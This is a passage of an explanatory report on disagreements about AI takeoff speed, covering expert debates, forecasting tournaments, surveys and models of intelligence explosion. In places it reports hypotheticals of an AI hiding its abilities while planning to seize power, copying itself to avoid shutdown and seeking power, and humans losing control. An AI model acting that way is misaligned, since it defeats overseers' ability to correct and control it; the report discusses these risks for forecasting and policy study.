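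In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion was that whoever leads an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson won in a sense, but his total fell by seven. Altogether, 20 fewer people voted for either side, so the debate may have left more people unsure than it converted.

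Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was how big and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general design of thinking are. If only a few big ones remain, the first team to find one could race ahead, whereas if there are thousands of small ones, rivals will find many of them at about the same time. This is a real crux, but nobody in 2011 could test it. It also bears more on how unequal progress will be than on how fast it will be, since a person could expect the world economy to start doubling every month and still take Hanson's side. Yudkowsky had himself suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a title for one of Hanson's posts.

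### Yudkowsky and Christiano

By 2021 the main defender of gradual takeoff was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. He and Yudkowsky argued in several posts and a long online chat, and spent much of the time looking for a prediction they disagreed on.

Christiano had already defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected a slow takeoff but gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would look very fast to almost everyone else.

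Yudkowsky did not accept world output as a test. Regulators might keep useful inventions such as self-driving cars off the market, and an AI that planned to seize power might hide its abilities until it was ready. Either way, output could stay flat and then jump even if the technology had improved smoothly. The test would also come too late to be of much use, because AI would already be transforming the world by the time world output doubled in four years.

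He also doubted that the technology would improve smoothly. The world got no warning from a slightly worse atomic bomb before the first one, and brains grew for hundreds of millions of years before one species of ape developed language, mathematics and spaceships. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to world domination.

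Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. He argued that AI companies want useful systems and will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it, which should leave less potential unused. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not been selecting humans for building nuclear plants either, but their brains turned out to be general enough to do it, and AI might cross a similar threshold.

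Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should carry little weight. He also noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano each had examples that favoured their own view. Yudkowsky had Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Christiano had chess programs, ships and the Industrial Revolution. Choosing among these comparisons means deciding which features of AI matter, and the two men disagreed about that.

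Their exchange on self-improvement was closer to today's dispute. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it. That has proved right, since AI systems now write most of the code in leading AI companies and none has started runaway self-improvement. But Yudkowsky can agree that mediocre systems come first and still expect a sudden jump after them.

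Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on because they had similar expectations for the next few years. A theory that AI will one day cross a threshold gives little basis for predicting next year's test scores. They settled for a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at no more than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

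Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano did, so somebody who had considered them equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this sort. The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because AI could master competition mathematics early whether or not progress from automated research compounds.

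Christiano's forecasts have since become more dramatic. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Someone who knew only that Christiano had been on the "slow" side would not have expected this forecast.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

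The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the most carefully measured search for cruxes, although it was about human extinction, not takeoff speed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament barely changed their forecasts over four months of discussion. Critics suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments, so FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact between them. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes this second study, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full account.

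FRI chose 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. The 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. FRI expected the 11 "concerned" participants to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent. It found them partly through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

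Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-hour call with a member of the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then suggest cruxes, usually with a moderator present. The sceptics also read about AI risk and questioned outside experts. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more.

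| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
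| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussions contributed little even to the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them citing the reaction of governments and the public to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and regulators were starting to respond. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error.

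Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two groups continued to disagree. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The concerned participants knew that sceptics distrust long chains of theory and think that killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants expect fast progress and think that giving AI the right goals is an unsolved problem. But people can repeat an argument without understanding it well, and some participants still complained that the other side had misread them.

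#### How much a crux can explain

To score a possible crux, FRI asked participants how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. Those answers and a participant's overall estimate of catastrophe determine their estimate if the event does *not* happen. Suppose Alice puts a catastrophe at 20 percent, gives a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her catastrophe estimate to 28 percent if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7 percent. FRI could then calculate how far apart two people should expect to be after learning whether the event happened.

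One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, so a combination of cruxes could explain more of the disagreement.

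The figure is so small partly for a mathematical reason. A person who expects evidence to raise their estimate should have raised it already, so their current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to ever moving to 1 percent. Such a sceptic has to expect that the answer to even the best question will probably change their estimate very little.

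The two groups also needed different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it trusted would change their minds. That may be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it doesn't show what evidence would persuade those people.

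#### What carries over to takeoff speed

Three of FRI's questions were close to the topic of takeoff. Two, "AI writes AI" and "Fast AI efficiency gains", were about events by 2030. The third was whether economic growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2070.

| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes AI | Sceptics | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
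| | Concerned | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Fast AI efficiency gains | Sceptics | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 15% | 32% | 23% |
| Growth above 15% | Sceptics | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 43% | 26% | 20% |

The groups disagreed strongly about whether growth would exceed 15 percent, with one putting the probability at 43 percent and the other at 2 percent. But even if growth did exceed 15 percent, the typical sceptic would still put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.5 percent, so agreeing on takeoff would have left most of their disagreement about extinction in place. Extinction also depends on much that comes after takeoff, such as the AI's goals and how governments respond. The groups' views on extinction barely moved in eight weeks, but this does not show that people's views on takeoff are equally fixed.

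The arithmetic also allows views on takeoff to shift more, because many sceptics of a fast takeoff do not put its probability near zero. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance can, without contradiction, believe there is up to a 40 percent chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 50 percent.

FRI's most suggestive result for takeoff is the pair of dates in the first table. The groups gave almost the same probability that AI will surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but their dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. The sceptics apparently expected a very long interval between capable AI and dominant AI. Some argued that physical abilities would matter too, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The dates are imperfect evidence, since an AI could be far more capable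 than humans and remain under their control. But they suggest that the groups disagreed about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI rather than about the arrival itself.

A workshop on takeoff could copy most of FRI's method, provided it makes clear what its conditional questions mean. One concerned participant said that a year of growth above 15 percent would lower their estimate of the risk, because humanity would have survived the arrival of very powerful AI for at least that year. Someone else might raise their estimate, taking the same growth as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived. The two would give opposite answers without necessarily disagreeing about whether growth itself is dangerous.

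### From debating to writing together

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had discussed their differences in public at least twice before they wrote anything together. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought them together to look for common ground, though the hosts said they did not want to force agreement. Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025) presented their next conversation as a debate between "runaway superintelligence" and "normal technology". The Georgetown workshop followed in July 2025, and in November the two men and three of their co-authors (Kapoor, Larsen and Eli Lifland) published "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" in Asterisk.

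The article finds common ground mainly by making agreement conditional. It uses "strong AGI" for AI that would match or surpass people in all areas. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. This makes their dispute look less like one between rival theories of AI in general and more like one about whether and when strong AGI will appear.

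They also agree that AI will soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks but may still fail at mundane tasks. They jointly support more transparency from AI companies, more expertise in government and monitoring for a secret intelligence explosion.

All this is useful to a policymaker who had assumed that the two camps would reject each other's proposals. But like the consensus at Georgetown, the agreement was fairly easy to reach, because people who assign very different odds to strong AGI can accept all of these statements. The article doesn't settle whether automated research will compound.

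### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

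Erdil said at the start of the conversation that the crux was how much one believes in a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research with a fixed amount of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. For this to happen, the feedback has to continue through many tenfold improvements, and it might then fit about ten years of progress into six months. In the simple model, *r* would have to start above 1 and stay there for a long time. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify much confidence in this, and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

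Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress would then accelerate a lot. He expected AI's present weaknesses, such as the large amount of data it needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly once that happened.

There may be two cruxes. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so his lower figure could come partly from expecting automation later, and not only from doubting that it would compound. Someone who gives full automation before 2029 a 25 percent chance, and an explosion after it an 80 percent chance, arrives at 20 percent overall, as does someone with those two figures reversed. The first person would change their mind if a company automated its research, while the second would want to see whether an explosion followed. A moderator could find out which of them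 Erdil resembles by asking him for both figures.

The gap between the two men is small by the standards of this debate. Evidence about four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would move a person from 20 to 50 percent. Moving FRI's median sceptic from 0.12 percent to the concerned group's 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

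Kokotajlo and Erdil were much further apart three years earlier. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023 with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, they estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, in 2027, and Erdil's was 40 years away, in 2063. Erdil's expected date seems to have moved about two decades earlier since then, while Kokotajlo's has hardly changed, although "full automation" in 2040 may not mean quite the same thing as the 2023 measure.

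The dialogue probably didn't cause this, since the two still disagreed widely at the end. Its more lasting benefit was that they described the worlds they expected in enough detail for others to check. A reader who later checked found that AI was progressing substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024. The reader's own forecast had moved about halfway from Cotra's view to Kokotajlo's.

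Patel changed his mind as well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He credits three months of debating people and watching AI progress in fields where answers are easy to check, so it is hard to say how much the debates contributed. A listener with no published position to defend may also change their mind more easily than the debaters do. Jane Street, which hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, seems to think such events are still worth holding. A sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) announced another panel for October 2026, with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla.

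### Acting together on different odds

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 percent matters little in practice. They thought either figure means society needs a realistic plan for how AI might transform the world. Patel adds that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

As at Georgetown, people with different odds can support the same action if it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose a precaution would prevent all the harm from an explosion and costs a twentieth as much as that harm. Anyone who puts the chance of an explosion above 5 percent, as both men do, should support it. Monitoring AI companies might be such a precaution. If another measure cost 40 percent as much as the harm, Kokotajlo should support it and Erdil should not.

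Some of FRI's sceptics reasoned similarly about extinction. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that most of humanity would die.

Measures that require large sacrifices are harder to agree on. Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Their different estimates of the probability of an intelligence explosion explain some of this disagreement, but their views on how well AI systems will treat people, which Patel calls another important crux, may also contribute. They might therefore still disagree about whether to pause even if they agreed on the probability of an explosion.

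## Does the answer depend on who is in the room?

Groups of experts have reached very different conclusions about an intelligence explosion. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that there would be one, while participants at Oxford two years later argued about how fast it would be. Who attends explains part of such differences, but when a meeting is held and how its questions are worded also matter.

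### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

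In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. The subgroup that studied these questions wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists felt comfortable. But the chairs' interim report includes neither that explanation nor a count of the sceptical members. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better, which suggests that members were not all doubting the same thing.

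AAAI's panellists were chosen for their standing in AI, while the Oxford conference attracted people interested in AI's future. Horvitz and Selman describe the panellists as leading AI researchers. Fewer than half of those who answered the Oxford poll worked in AI or any other part of computer science. On average, though, respondents rated their earlier involvement with the subject close to "minor research focus / sustained study".

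The two groups also started from different material. The panel set out to review fears and hopes that its members associated with science fiction and futurists, whereas the Oxford participants had read a long draft in which Bostrom took an intelligence explosion seriously. The same 25 people on the panel might have written a different report if they had read that draft first.

Views also changed with time. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that warnings about AI in 2009 had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as alarmist. About five years later, he saw a change among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines had begun to make sense of images and sounds. Horvitz and another panellist, Sheila McIlraith, co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which calls preparation for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority.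 Nobody outside the panel knows whether either of them was a sceptic in 2009, and two people can't represent all 25 panellists. But any difference between a meeting in 2009 and one in 2025 could come from the change of people, 16 years of new evidence, or both.

### Asking the whole field

A survey can show whether a panel's view was typical. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They asked respondents about events after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

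One question described an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents said how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. Other questions were about what would happen within 2 or 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
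|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical respondent thus gave the argument about even odds but did not expect a fast takeoff. The first row also doesn't show how divided respondents were. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, only 21 percent chose the middle option. Half thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct, and 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely.

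If organisers drew 25 people at random from a field divided like that, doubters would outnumber supporters in about six panels out of seven. Selman's account suggests that AI researchers were even more doubtful in 2009. A random panel at Asilomar would probably also have leaned sceptical, so the scepticism there needs no special explanation, such as organisers avoiding believers.

#### How typical were the respondents?

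Surveys also have a selection problem, because people can decline to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, reports that 15 percent of roughly 20,000 researchers responded to the 2023 survey. Doubters made up half of the respondents in 2016, but if they had been half as likely to reply as everyone else, they would have made up two thirds of the field.

AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by paying respondents and describing the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. Only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad as the whole sample, 5 percent.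 This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5 percent figure, but weaker evidence about the explosion questions, which only some respondents received. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* reports 299 answers in 2023 to the question about the argument for an explosion.

The surveys also show how much the wording of a question can change the answer, even among the same people. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents, chosen at random, for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible. They asked the rest for the probability by certain fixed years. Answers to the first question implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116. Two workshops that asked different questions could easily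 differ by decades even if they invited the same people.

Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the medians on the explosion questions did not change. Researchers may have learned that powerful AI was closer without learning anything about what would follow. The medians may also have missed a modest shift, because the answer options were 20 points wide.

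All these figures are out of date, because respondents gave them before AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its blog lists no results.

### Employer, discipline and prior interest

Interviews by Field and colleagues in 2025 provide the clearest recent evidence that views differ by employer. Most of the seven researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. The nine academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Academics also expressed more doubt about explosive growth.

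The split had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while a company researcher thought the change would be gradual and was already under way. With groups this small, two or three different interviewees could have changed the pattern. Field and colleagues also did not sample at random. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of them found through personal contacts, recommendations and a training programme in AI safety. They found another seven by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion". This makes it less surprising that 20 of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

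Even people with similar jobs can disagree widely. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which might automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit. The optimists' forecast has been more accurate so far. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic exceeded 80 percent by May 2026, and that some staff at leading companies hand over all their coding to AI. But a workshop organiser in 2024 could have heard either forecast from the same profession, depending on which two people they invited.

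The Oxford poll was too small to show whether respondents' academic discipline matters. Geography may make more of a difference. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than those with degrees from North America. Yet some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that doubt about an intelligence explosion was widespread among researchers in China. These findings are compatible because when human-level AI arrives and how fast takeoff happens are separate questions. They also concern different people, since many researchers with Asian degrees work outside Asia.

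When people choose whether to attend, their prior interest can make a very large difference to the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Before any speaker had a chance to persuade them, the audience gave a median chance of about 50 percent that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, against 5 percent for the researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys were more than two years apart and the event's organisers had changed the question slightly.

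Interest and knowledge are hard to separate. Field's earlier survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the people least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, but it could also be because of who was surveyed. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which attracts people who are already worried and then teaches them the vocabulary. Surveying them alongside ordinary conference authors would produce the same link even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind.

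### Do laboratory staff know more, or have more at stake?

Staff of leading AI companies know things that outsiders don't, because they use models before release and can see how much the models help with research. Chan and colleagues note that much of the data needed to judge the likelihood of an intelligence explosion exists only inside these companies. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders had watched capabilities grow for years and had seen successive arguments for an imminent slowdown fail.

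Company employees also have more at stake. Some of the interviewees pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their technology will do. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, employees may have expected fast progress before they saw any internal data. But commercial interest does not explain everything. In July 2026, 1,300 employees asked the US government for ways to pace automated AI development, which would not obviously help their employers raise money.

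Academics have incentives to be skeptical of an intelligence explosion. One doctoral student said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics see a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Company researchers, by contrast, said that their leaders encouraged such discussions. If each workplace rewards one kind of opinion, disagreement at a workshop that invites both groups will reflect social pressures as well as differences in evidence.

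People who have left the companies could help separate these causes, because they have seen internal evidence but may have less reason to please an employer. If they sided with current staff, knowledge or an earlier belief in fast progress would be the better explanation, whereas the incentives of the job would look more important if they sided with academics. The study by Field and colleagues included only four former employees, and their views were too mixed to settle the question. Some may also still own shares in their old companies.

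### Experts against general forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared forecasts from 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and biology, and the rest superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

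| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

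The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they provide little more evidence than one result would.

The specialists' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated the growth of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but specialists did so by more. Perhaps people who choose a field tend to expect rapid progress in its technology, and in AI that expectation happened to be right. AI specialists at a workshop might share this tendency without having any special insight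 into takeoff.

An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how he compared forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. A group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

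Over all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, however, the group a forecaster belonged to made little difference to accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, over five times as much. An organiser who wants better short-term forecasts would therefore probably gain more from combining answers than from choosing whom to invite.

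Accuracy on short-term questions is a poor guide to whom to believe about takeoff speed. In the tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI, which helped score a survey of predictions for 2025, similarly found that people who expected powerful AI soon predicted about as accurately as those who expected it late.

Who is invited can matter most for what a group predicts will happen after AI research speeds up. In METR's pilot survey, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the odds of a threefold acceleration if AI could do month-long research projects. But for each of four extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close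 the gap. A workshop of superforecasters might therefore accept much of what the experts say about research and still give much lower odds of extreme effects on society.

### Selection, information or influence?

Suppose the participants in a workshop conclude that an intelligence explosion is more likely than most AI researchers think. They may have believed this before they were invited, which would be a selection effect. They may have learned something at the meeting that would persuade other researchers too. Or they may have moved toward the views of the most confident or respected people present. A final report usually looks the same in all three cases, but private estimates collected at several points can help tell them apart.

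| Who gives the estimate, and when | Average chance of an explosion (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| A random sample of AI researchers | 30% |
| Participants, when they accept the invitation | 45% |
| Participants, after reading the background papers | 50% |
| Participants, after the discussion | 60% |

In this example, 15 of the 30 points come from selection and 5 from the papers. The last 10 are harder to interpret, because people in a discussion share facts and arguments but also put social pressure on each other. Organisers could randomly split participants into several groups and give them all the same evidence. If the groups finished close together, shared information would be a plausible cause. If each group moved toward the view of its own early majority or its most senior member, social pressure would be more likely. Organisers could also give another random group a written summary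 of the arguments, without names, and see whether reading it changed people's views as much as attending the discussion did.

The 2022 tournament collected some of this information. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made their own forecasts and then joined groups made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found that neither side then changed the other's views much, so most of the gap in their views on long-term risk can't be explained by influence during the tournament or by facts that one side could have told the other. The gap more likely came from outlooks people brought with them, or from experience that is hard to put into an argument.

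Surveying the same researchers before and after they join a company would help explain the views of company staff. If researchers who are about to join already expect a faster takeoff than colleagues who stay in universities, selection explains some of the difference. If they expect a faster takeoff after joining than they did before, they may have learned from internal data or absorbed their new colleagues' views. Outside auditors could help separate these two explanations. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard measures of research automation to governments and independent auditors. If auditors who saw the data came to agree with company staff without working among them, that would be evidence that the staff know something important.

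The easiest missing data to collect would come from people who are invited but don't take part. Field and colleagues invited 157 researchers whom they did not interview. An organiser could put one question about takeoff speed in every invitation and ask people to answer it even if they can't attend. Some would ignore it, but the replies would give at least a rough idea of how far the participants' views differed from those of people who stayed away.

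## Why are participants so confident when the arguments are weak?

People who are sure about takeoff speed often picture the process so clearly that one outcome seems obvious before anyone has measured the steps. This is probably the main reason they are more confident than their arguments justify, although nobody has tested this explanation directly on views about takeoff. Some of their confidence may still be reasonable, because it can come from experience or private information that is hard to convey in a meeting.

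Some participants at both Oxford and Georgetown held strong, opposing views. If one group gives a fast takeoff a 90 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent on the same evidence, at least one of them is probably misjudging what the evidence supports.

### What makes an argument about takeoff weak?

Arguments on both sides tend to have the same faults. Some rest on a single comparison, such as with human evolution or the history of economic growth. Others rely on a factor that would speed up or slow down progress, with no estimate of how much, or assume their own conclusion.

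#### Relying on one comparison

In 2013, Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that an AI should do better still, because it could use each gain in intelligence to improve its own hardware and algorithms, which humans have never been able to do with their brains. Yudkowsky calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified". It also relies on a single lineage that stops at human level, so it tells us little about how hard further steps would be.

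Another argument extrapolates from the history of economic growth. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes how Hanson fitted three periods of steady growth to estimates of world output. The doubling times were about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. If a fourth period sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every 9 to 16 days. But the extrapolation relies on only two transitions, and the fitted industrial growth rate is about four times the world economy's current rate.

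The same data can support opposite conclusions. Theodore Modis, a forecaster, collected turning points in evolution and history and found that an S-curve fit them best, with the present near the midpoint, where growth starts to slow. The futurist Ray Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade.

People who expect a slow takeoff often point out that rapid growth tends to level off. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. But population growth slowed largely because people had fewer children, which has no obvious counterpart in AI research. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that treating S-curves as a natural pattern groups very different processes together.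 Even if AI progress follows an S-curve, the comparison does not show how high it will go before levelling off.

#### Formulas that contain the answer

Sandberg found many formulas for accelerating growth in populations, economies and technology, but a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He warned that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that produce one. He also found the opposite bias among economists, who usually chose equations that rule out "unrealistic" explosive growth.

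One of the models Sandberg reviewed shows how an assumption can determine the result. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled what would follow near-human AI. In his equations, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial, and money spent on computing adds artificial researchers. With three budgets, each a tenth of the one before, growth becomes infinite after 4.6, 11 and 21.5 years. Growth becomes infinite with any budget above zero, because the model leaves out the growing difficulty of research.

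Ord shows how much can depend on the choice of formula. Let *A* be a system's ability. If *A* grows at a rate equal to *A*^1.1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. If it grows at a rate equal to *A* × log *A*, it never becomes infinite, although it still grows faster than exponentially. The formula with the logarithm gives faster growth at every level of *A* from about 3 to about 3 quadrillion. The other formula overtakes it for good only above that range, far beyond anything researchers could have measured.

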